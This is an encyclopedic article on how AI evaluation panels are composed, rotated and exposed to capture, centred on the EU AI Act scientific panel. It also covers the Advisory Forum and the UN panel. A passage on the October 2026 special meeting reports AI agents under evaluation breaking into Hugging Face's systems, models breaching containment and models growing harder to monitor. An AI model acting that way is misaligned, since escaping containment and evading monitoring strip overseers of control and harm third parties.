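# Expert panels that evaluate AI systems: composition, rotation and the risk of capture

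## How expert panels are built and renewed, and how they go wrong

An artificial intelligence (AI) expert panel is a named group of specialists whom a government, an international body or a company appoints to give a collective judgement on AI systems or the risks they pose. It may judge how capable or dangerous a system is, or whether its provider (the company that develops it and places it on the market) has described it truthfully. Medicine, banking and nuclear safety have relied on outside experts for much longer than AI has, and many proposals for choosing, paying and replacing AI experts borrow from those fields.

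### Why people judge AI systems

Most AI testing is automatic. A program gives a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and scores its answers against a key. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the scores no longer separate them and somebody has to write harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) traces the hardest questions to elite specialists, whose judgement is scarce and expensive, and argues that hiring more annotators does not replace that judgement. An automatic score on a difficult test therefore depends on the expert judgement used to write the questions and the key.

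Some effects of AI systems have no answer key to score against. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives the examples of a user's autonomy, dependence on a system and "cognitive offloading", or letting the machine do one's thinking. These effects arise between a person and a system, often over a long time, and are harder to turn into test items than closed tasks are. The need for an outside evaluation can also depend on how a model is used, so a score for the model alone can't settle it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening calls for an outside evaluation.

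Human judgement is hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on the decisions that European executives face, favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also gets harder every year, because the organisers lose touch with the experts who judged the earlier ones. One way around this is to write down the experts' reasoning as standards for an AI judge to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tried this on AI news reporting, where the automated judges matched the consensus of human experts on the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of answers. People still had to supply the standards and the consensus used to check the judges.

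### Four kinds of body

A government or an international organisation appoints the members of an official panel, under a law or resolution that defines the panel's task. The European Union and the United Nations each have one for AI. The appointing authority has no product to sell, though it may have political reasons to prefer some experts to others.

When a provider appoints its own panel, it picks the members, writes their remit, pays them and can dissolve the panel at any time unless it has limited its own power to do so. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, shows how far a company can go in limiting that power. Kalkar and colleagues describe an irrevocable trust into which Meta initially put $130 million for six years. The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent before any contract ends.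 The Board still relies on Meta to top up the fund.

Outside evaluating organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, employ their own staff and publish under their own name. Most of their work is done at a provider's invitation or paid for by the provider, and some of their staff now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. American states have begun to give such organisations a legal role. In September 2026, California passed a framework that allows them to earn an official designation but does not require developers to use a designated organisation. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028.

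Pools of paid graders are the loosest arrangement. A laboratory or research group hires physicians, lawyers or managers to score a model's answers, usually against a written guide, and then combines the scores. The graders don't have to meet or give a joint opinion. They don't hold seats that they could lose, but they also have no standing to object to how others use their scores.

Any of these bodies can draw on a standing expert network, which is a lasting pool of experts or evaluating organisations from which an authority chooses people for particular tasks.

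### Terms, interests and recusal

A term of office is the fixed period for which an authority appoints a member, after which it reappoints the member or fills the seat with someone else. The whole panel comes up for renewal at once if all terms end on the same date, but only part of it does if the terms are staggered to end on different dates. Selection often finds more suitable candidates than there are seats, and the authority can keep the rest on a reserve list and fill vacancies from it without holding a new competition. This saves months when a member resigns, but the list goes out of date quickly because AI changes so fast.

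A declaration of interests is a member's written statement of the jobs, contracts, shareholdings and family ties that could bias their judgement. A member with such an interest may not have to leave the panel. Recusal lets them stand aside from the decision it affects and take part in everything else. This works well when the interest involves one company out of many, but badly when the panel has only three or four companies to judge and half its members have worked for one of them.

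A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and judging it, in either order. It is meant to limit the revolving door, the movement of staff between companies and the bodies that judge them. A gap before joining a panel gives old loyalties time to fade. A gap after leaving gives members less reason to please a company while they serve, because they cannot take a job there immediately afterward.

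### Newcomers and established experts

A panel's newcomer share is the fraction of its members serving their first term. A high share brings in people who know the current systems and have had little time to grow close to the companies through the panel's work. A low share keeps people who remember what the panel decided last time and why, and whom ministers and executives take seriously. These members have also had the most time to form ties with the companies.

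In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) weigh the trade-offs of rotation and cooling-off periods for outside evaluators. Rotating evaluators between reviews reduces their familiarity with the company's staff and the risk of capture across repeated engagements, but every replacement must learn the company's internal systems afresh, and the evaluating organisation needs enough people to rotate. Cooling-off periods restrict careers and may put off recruits. Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket ban on anyone with past connections to a leading AI company, since so few people have the expertise, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Where rotation is impossible, they propose that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work inside the company review the findings from time to time. They support their position with reasoning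 and with the rules of auditing, banking supervision and nuclear power, where rotation or cooling-off requirements already exist.

Rotation limits the ties to industry that members form while they serve on a panel, but not the ties they bring with them. The person with the most current knowledge of a leading AI model may well have left the company that built it last year, and still have friends there and perhaps shares. Panels need declarations of interest, recusal and cooling-off periods to deal with those ties. A panel's turnover is therefore at best loosely related to its independence.

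### The arithmetic of renewal

How many newcomers a panel has depends on two rules: how often the authority reappoints members whose term has ended, and whether it limits the number of terms. Let p be the share of eligible members who get another term, and k the largest number of terms anyone may serve. Suppose the panel has reached a steady state, in which the same number of newcomers, n, joins at the start of every term. One term later pn of them are still there, two terms later p²n, and so on up to the cap. The size of the panel is therefore n(1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹), which equals n(1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p). Dividing n by that total gives

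newcomer share = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ).

Without a cap, pᵏ drops out of the formula and the newcomer share is 1 − p. The average number of terms a member serves in total is one divided by the newcomer share.

Take 60 seats and two-year terms, the size and term of the European Union's scientific panel on AI, and suppose that 70 per cent of eligible members stay on each time. With no cap, 18 of the 60 are newcomers and a member serves 6.7 years on average. About 21 members are in their fourth term or later. A cap of three terms removes that last group, raises the number of newcomers to about 27 and cuts average service to 4.4 years. The effect of a cap varies a good deal with p:

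| Share reappointed | No cap | Cap of three terms | Cap of two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 newcomers, 4.0 years | 34 newcomers, 3.5 years | 40 newcomers, 3.0 years |
| 70% | 18 newcomers, 6.7 years | 27 newcomers, 4.4 years | 35 newcomers, 3.4 years |
| 90% | 6 newcomers, 20 years | 22 newcomers, 5.4 years | 32 newcomers, 3.8 years |

A three-term cap hardly affects the number of newcomers if half the members leave when their terms end anyway, but it nearly quadruples that number if reappointment is close to automatic. A cap of k terms also guarantees that at least one seat in k goes to a newcomer on average, even if the authority reappoints everyone it can.

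The formula assumes that first-term and third-term members are equally likely to stay, and it leaves out mid-term resignations, which raise turnover. It also takes several terms to become accurate for a new panel, because if the founding members all start together, those who keep being reappointed reach the cap together. With 60 seats, 70 per cent reappointment and a three-term cap, the number of newcomers in successive terms is 60, 18, 18, 39, 24, 24 and 31, and it only gradually settles near 27. The jump to 39 comes six years after the founding, when about 29 original members reach their limit and take most of the panel's institutional memory with them.

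Staggering terms spreads out the arrival of newcomers without changing their long-run share. If half the founders of the same panel start with a one-year term, 30 terms end each year from then on, and the jump of 39 becomes two jumps of about 19, a year apart. Staggering also keeps some experience on the panel under the strictest cap, a single term with no renewal. Every member then counts as a newcomer under the formula, but half have served at least a year.

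Staggered terms also slow an authority that wants to replace a panel whose verdicts it dislikes. When all terms end together, it can replace all 60 members in a day. With 30 seats due each year, it can fill exactly half at the first round and has to wait another year for a majority. Smaller, more frequent rounds do not lengthen the wait. With 15 seats due every six months, the authority gains a majority at the third round, again a year after the first. In general, the gap between the first round and the one that produces a majority is between a third and a half of a term, so long terms protect a panel better than frequent rounds do. Six-year terms with a third of the seats due every two years would delay a new majority until two years after the first round. None of this helps if the authority can dismiss members mid-term or add seats. Nor does any timetable remove the incentive created by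 reappointment, since a member who wants a second term has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

### Capture by money, information and outlook

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. The older such a commission became, Olney wrote, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". He was predicting what is now called regulatory capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, although it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

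George Stigler set out the economic theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He went further than Olney and held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".) An industry can ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new rivals and measures against substitute products. It often succeeds because informing themselves and voting on each measure would take voters too much time and effort, so they leave wide discretion to their representatives. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railroads ran short hauls, the traffic that trucks threatened most, and looser where farmers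 owned many trucks and the roads were good.

Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is real but object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Every regulation moves income from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll remarked, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. Under their narrower definition, regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about, so a motive or a benefit alone does not establish capture. Anyone alleging capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

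Hardly any case meets this definition. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, as probably the closest, but they find the evidence of intent and action incomplete even there. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is difficult to identify. Proving that an AI panel had been captured would mean showing what a sound verdict looked like, that the panel's verdicts moved away from it in the provider's favour, and that the provider worked to move them. Outsiders rarely see enough of a panel's deliberations to show all this. They can usually establish that a panel is exposed to capture, for instance because its funds or information come from the company it judges, which is a reason for safeguards but not proof of capture.

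Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when regulation still helps the public, but less than it should. Capture can produce more rules, but in what they call corrosive capture, firms get existing rules weakened or left unenforced. For an AI panel, corrosive capture seems more likely, since a lenient verdict saves a provider money and time. The theory doesn't fit a company's own panel well. Such a panel depends on the company from the start, so whether it ever had the means to disagree matters more than whether somebody captured it.

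Money is the oldest channel of capture, though it seldom takes the form of a bribe. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) lists the routes in traditional theory: an agency may depend on the firms for funding, the firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation to credit rating before the 2008 crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could take the securities to another. AI companies now choose and pay their evaluators in much the same way.

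Experts who depend on a firm for information can be captured even if nobody pays them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modeled this kind of dependence in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, only the firm understands the consequences of different policies, and the agency learns about them by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wanted. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, so the agency has less to learn from. AI fits these assumptions closely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an assessor who needs access to the next model therefore has a reason to avoid findings that might end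 the relationship. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that rapid innovation and concentrated resources also make an industry prone to capture.

Too much information can have the same effect as too little. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) studies American environmental rule-making, where the law requires agencies to consider everything submitted to them. Well-funded parties can send in so much technical material that poorer groups drop out and officials struggle to keep up. Wagner argues that this happens even when officials are determined to resist, and sometimes when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the unintended version would not count as capture. The distinction matters little for panel design, because eight part-time experts with two weeks to read ten thousand pages will struggle whatever the sender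 intended.

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest form of capture to see. Kwak calls it cultural capture and describes three ways it can affect even an honest, well-informed official. People favour the views of those they regard as members of their own group, those they consider to have higher status, and those in their social circle. The evidence comes partly from experiments. Officers in training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people whom the organisers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's own regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken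 the employee for one of the visitors.

The experiments show that such biases exist, but not that they decided any regulation. Kwak concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because an official who comes to share the industry's view usually has respectable arguments for it as well, and no one can rerun the decision without the friendships. Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only where firms set out to create it at the public's expense, while Kwak's concept also covers cases in which the industry's position was a plausible reading of the public interest. If Kwak is right, filling a panel with newcomers is a mixed remedy. They have had less time to make friends in the industry, but a junior academic facing the chief scientist of a famous company may defer more readily than a more experienced panelist would.

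### Judgement drift

A panel can also go wrong without anyone trying to influence it. In judgement drift, the standard experts apply changes over time, so the same work would get a different verdict. Graders who have read a thousand good answers may come to expect more of the next one, or may tire and let faults pass. Capture moves verdicts towards the interest of the party being judged, whereas drift can make them harsher as easily as more lenient and need not benefit anyone. Experts can detect drift by judging a fixed set of items, called an anchor set, again in every round. Declaring interests does not help, since the drifting expert may have nothing to declare. Rotation can make matters worse, because replacing members to prevent capture brings in people who read the same criteria differently.

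## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces those rules with a small staff. Shortly before its full powers began in August 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the Office. The panel warns the Office about dangerous models, advises it on which models pose a "systemic risk" and how to evaluate them, and helps national authorities supervise AI products on the market.

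### Seats and terms

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission selects members from applicants to a public call and decides before each term how many to appoint, up to 60. At least four-fifths of them, or 48 on a full panel, must be nationals of the 27 member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the Union. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies from there, or if including it would leave the panel short of expertise in an important field. Gender counts only between equally qualified candidates, when the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

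The panel's reserve list is valid for one term, and anyone the Commission appoints from it to replace a member serves only the rest of that term. All the seats therefore come up for renewal together every two years.

Members may serve any number of terms. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and their terms in those posts can be renewed only once. Nothing in the regulation stops the Commission from keeping or replacing all 60 members in 2028.

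### Tasks, alerts and requests for information

The Commission, after consulting the chair, can appoint a rapporteur to lead a task and two contributors to help, so three people may do most of the work on it. It considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. Members can volunteer for these roles, but the Commission decides. It pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other members are reimbursed for travel and, in some cases, subsistence.

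The panel's main power to act on its own initiative is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk in the Union. Any of its members can start preparing one, but a simple majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60, must vote to issue it. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it or close it, though it can pause this period by asking for more information. The Office can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, or require the provider to reduce the risk. If it decides to act, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on the measures.

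An alert needs a majority of all members, so recusal has the same effect as a vote against. If ten of the 60 members stand aside because of ties to the company, 31 of the remaining 50 must agree (62 per cent). If 20 stand aside, the figure rises to 78 per cent. An alert will therefore be hardest to pass against the companies with the most ties to the research community, which are also likely to have the most capable models. The panel's rules of procedure can make voting easier by allowing a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection count as agreeing, but this does not change the effect of recusals.

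The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a provider, with the backing of only a third of its members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must explain why the task is impossible without the information and why a smaller request would not be enough. The AI Office weighs the request against the provider's trade secrets and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, for a limited time. The other members who supported the request may later have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence when voting on an alert.

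Only a rapporteur can make such a request, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs. Members who suspect that a model is dangerous can begin an alert without anyone's permission, but may need the Commission's cooperation to get evidence for it. They would also be unpaid, because the fees cover only tasks that the AI Office requests. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission decides who joins the panel, who stays on it and who gets its paid work. This makes it easier for the panel to stay independent of the companies than of the Commission, which could matter if an alert implied that the AI Office had overlooked something.

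### The independence rule

The Commission changed how independent of AI providers panel members had to be. The draft regulation of October 2024 said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, and only those without any conflict of interest could be selected. The final version requires that, during their term, experts be neither employed by a provider nor in a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". LexisNexis, the legal publisher, described this as a narrowing from a ban on any potential interest to a requirement of independence from providers.

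The most obvious difference is that the draft barred members from owning stock in a provider, while the final rule does not mention stock. A shareholder can therefore join the panel as long as they declare the holding and the Commission is satisfied. The final rule also requires somebody to judge which contracts "could affect" a person's independence.

Without such a qualifier, a ban could exclude many of the academics the European Commission wanted. The AI Act's definition of a provider covers public authorities and other bodies as well as companies, so a university that puts its own AI system on the market might count as one, and all its professors are its employees. Yet the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which invited applications that June, left the qualifier out. It ruled out any current employee or contractor of a provider,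 both when applying and throughout the term.

Applicants to the panel must complete a declaration of interests. They must list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and advisory board seats from the past five years if the organisation had an interest in the panel's field. They must also list research funding, whether it went to them or to their institution, and current shareholdings that exceed €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5 per cent of its votes. The declaration also covers the interests of partners, parents and children, but not those of siblings or close friends.

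A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict of interest, including one that others could reasonably perceive. They can then reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as excluding them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Neither the regulation nor the call includes a cooling-off period, so someone who left an AI company a week before applying could meet the employment condition, and a member could take a job at one a week after leaving the panel.

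### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wanted a much stricter approach to conflicts of interest. In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the United States: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." They argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that such ties were too common for officials to manage, although Article 68(4) of the AI Act tells the AI Office to do so. They also warned that providers would challenge decisions in court, and win, if the panel was not objectively impartial.

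The weak point in their case is the supply of experts. They cite Jonathan Kanter, then the top American antitrust official, who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in a range of fields. They also tell the Commission that it will easily fill the panel with excellent and impartial people, because European governments fund the best academics. Both could be true, but the more widespread the capture of academia, the more good candidates a strict rule would exclude. ICCL's alternative proposal was to put experts with conflicts on a separate advisory forum, where the Commission could still hear from them.

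ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) proposed amendments to the draft regulation, including one that would make applicants ineligible if their declarations revealed any conflict of interest. It also pointed out that the draft required members to have no conflicts but told officials to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when assigning tasks. The Commission resolved this contradiction by dropping the requirement, the opposite of what ICCL wanted. ICCL also wanted a deadline for the AI Office's replies to the panel, which the draft lacked, and the final regulation gives the Office two weeks. The final regulation kept the protection of trade secrets, which ICCL wanted to delete. It still doesn't provide for a public record of the Office's decisions on requests for information, which the Office reports to the AI Board, a body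 of national representatives.

Kai Zenner (2025) argued nearly the opposite in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published after applications closed. Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the European Parliament, had worked on the negotiations over the Act. He wanted the Commission to appoint people who test advanced models for a living, including members in their twenties and thirties, and to avoid "a panel of retirees". Such people often have research grants from AI companies or contracts to find weaknesses in the companies' models by attacking them. He thought these ties need not be a problem if enough other members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

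Zenner also criticised the national quotas, which the member states had insisted on. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert in the most advanced AI, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions that let it leave a country out. His worry about generalists is plausible, since earlier European expert groups had, he wrote, been closer to public service than to the technology. But he did not compare panels with and without quotas, or discuss how quotas can reduce the risk of capture. A panel chosen purely for experience with the most advanced models would come from a few organisations whose staff know one another well, and Kwak's cultural capture is most likely in that setting.

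### The court's test of impartiality

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already rejected the idea that a group's balance can make up for one member's conflict of interest, in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024, case C-291/22 P). A French company had challenged the refusal of its drug Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had given the drug a negative opinion, and the company asked for a re-examination. The agency's committee then consulted outside experts. One of them advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen, and another was leading a clinical trial of AD 04, a different company's treatment for the same condition. The second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused the drug in July 2020.

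A lower court dismissed the company's complaint. It found that the agency's own policy allowed both experts to take part, that the group had reached its opinion collectively, and that the company could not point to anything either expert had said that showed bias. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024. It held that every EU body must offer enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias", and drew several consequences:

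- A single member with a conflict of interest is enough to taint the procedure.
- A collective opinion does not cure the defect, because each member can have considerable influence on confidential discussions.
- The member need not have chaired or coordinated the group.
- The complaining company does not have to prove that anyone was actually biased, which would be impossible when the discussions are secret.

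The Court accepted that the need for the best scientific advice can justify allowing some ties, provided the restrictions on a member are proportionate to the interest. ICCL would have liked it to require bodies to eliminate every tie. But an agency cannot use a shortage of experts as an excuse for restrictions too weak to guarantee an impartial procedure. Letting someone with a current interest in a rival product join the group without any restriction went too far.

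The judges annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, according to the Court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). They also faulted the agency for setting up a temporary group when the company had asked for the agency's standing advisory group on psychiatry. The judgment affected other drugs within days. According to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*, the agency discarded the advice its neurology group had given on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi at a meeting on 11 March, three days before the judgment. This delayed the drug's approval process, although the problem had nothing to do with the drug itself.

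The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees impartial treatment, and this binds the Commission in AI cases too. It is less clear how far a conflict of interest on the scientific panel would endanger a decision. The Court stressed that the medical experts' opinion could be decisive, whereas the AI Office has to evaluate an alert itself and can close it. A company would probably have a better argument if the conflict involved one of the three members who advise the Office on measures against that company, because they influence the decision more directly. The Commission can reduce that risk by choosing the three carefully, which is easier with a panel of 60 than with one of eight.

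### The members appointed in June 2026

The European Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025, closed them in September and announced the members on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office began enforcement. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes 60 experts with experience in fields such as advanced AI, technical auditing and industry. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

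According to the European Commission's published list, 49 members are nationals of EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum, and 11 are from elsewhere, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States. Every member state has at least one national on the panel, although Zenner had suggested leaving some out. Of the 30 EU and EEA countries, only Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) reached the limit of three.

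Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo count as Irish, Italian and Spanish, but the University of Cambridge lists all three as members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Conversely, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who fill Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese places among the 11.

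The Commission says only that most members work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Some of the academics are close colleagues. Five members have a connection to the Cambridge centre, including two who used to belong to it. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of the panel's 60 members as its own. None of these connections is a conflict under the rules, and some would exist in any small field, but they may make the panel's views less independent of one another than its size suggests.

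At least four members have worked for organisations that evaluate AI models: Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk at METR and Adam Gleave at FAR.AI. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026). At least three used to work for large providers: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. The rule on current employment does not affect these three, and they have the kind of inside knowledge that Zenner wanted. Brundage left OpenAI only in 2024, so that job falls within the five years the declaration covers.

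Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo would provide some of its embedded evaluators. Read literally, both the regulation and the call exclude only people who are themselves employees or contractors of a provider. An agreement of this kind is between the company and the evaluating organisation, so a member whose organisation has the contract can stay on the panel. ICCL's amendment might have removed such a member.

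The declaration covers interests that the ban does not. Members must update it whenever their circumstances change, for example when the evaluator they work for signs a new agreement with a provider. If that provider were OpenAI, officials could then keep the member off cases about OpenAI. Under the Hopveus judgment, this may not be enough. The expert running the AD 04 trial had no stake in Hopveus, only in a competitor. By analogy, Anthropic or Google could object to a panel member whose organisation works with OpenAI, without having to show that the member had done anything wrong. The analogy is imperfect, because an evaluator does not profit from OpenAI's sales as a drug's developer profits from the drug, and may well publish findings that embarrass OpenAI. But if the objection succeeded, the member would have to stand aside from cases about most of the leading companies and could do little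 of the work they were appointed to do.

### The Advisory Forum

Companies can advise the Commission and the AI Board through a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which Article 67 of the Act creates to provide technical advice. The European Commission's *Article 67* explains that the Forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. A company that has to follow a technical standard knows things about its costs and defects that an independent academic may not, and it can share them in the Forum as an interested party. The company does not vote on alerts or help choose which models the AI Office investigates.

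The European Commission selected 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. The Forum also has five permanent members, which are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations. The selected members serve two years and can renew once. They openly represent interests, and their service is limited in a way that service on the independent scientific panel is not. In November 2026 the members elected two chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial ones.

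The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat on the Forum, doubts that the membership is balanced. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counts 36 members from registered nonprofits, about a fifth of the total, and asks whether the Forum will turn into "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". That does not mean companies hold the other four-fifths, since academics also have seats. ECNL's complaint about timing is more concrete, because selection took nine months from the closing date and the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems during that time without the Forum's advice.

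Separating the two bodies keeps companies' representatives off the panel, but companies can still influence it. The panel may hold hearings with outside parties if three members ask for one and the chair agrees, and it must publish who took part and what it concluded. Its chair and vice-chair also attended the Forum's November meeting to discuss how the bodies could work together. The panel probably needs such contact to understand the industry, and at least most of it happens on the record.

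### The special meeting of October 2026

The panel faced its first real test within months. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A press release from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described the break-in as combining a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member of the European one. By October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a company's testing environment.

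The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said the same day that Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents. The timing does not prove that she ignored the panel, whose members may have agreed with her, but the public has not seen a written opinion from them.

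The meeting did have a practical result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Risto Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The requests were the Office's own, so they did not need authorisation from 20 panel members. The panel's influence was informal, and outsiders cannot tell which questions came from its members or whether the Office rejected any.

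The panel first met in person on 23 November to plan work on topics including evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions neither a formal opinion nor a qualified alert. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, since the AI Office was already investigating them. The alert power will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the Office has missed or would prefer not to investigate. At least 31 members would then have to agree to issue an alert, and the Commission, which would receive it, would also decide which of them to reappoint in 2028.

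## The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

On 26 August 2025, while the European Commission was still recruiting its experts, the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence through resolution 79/325. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field. It publishes an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that the same resolution set up. The panel does not advise a regulator and has no power over any company's models.

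### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) split the selection of panel members between the Secretary-General and the Assembly. After an open call, Secretary-General António Guterres drew up a list of 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 was appointed.

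Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres called their review independent. It was independent of governments and companies but not of the UN, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the panel's secretariat. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. The Assembly voted on it eight days later.

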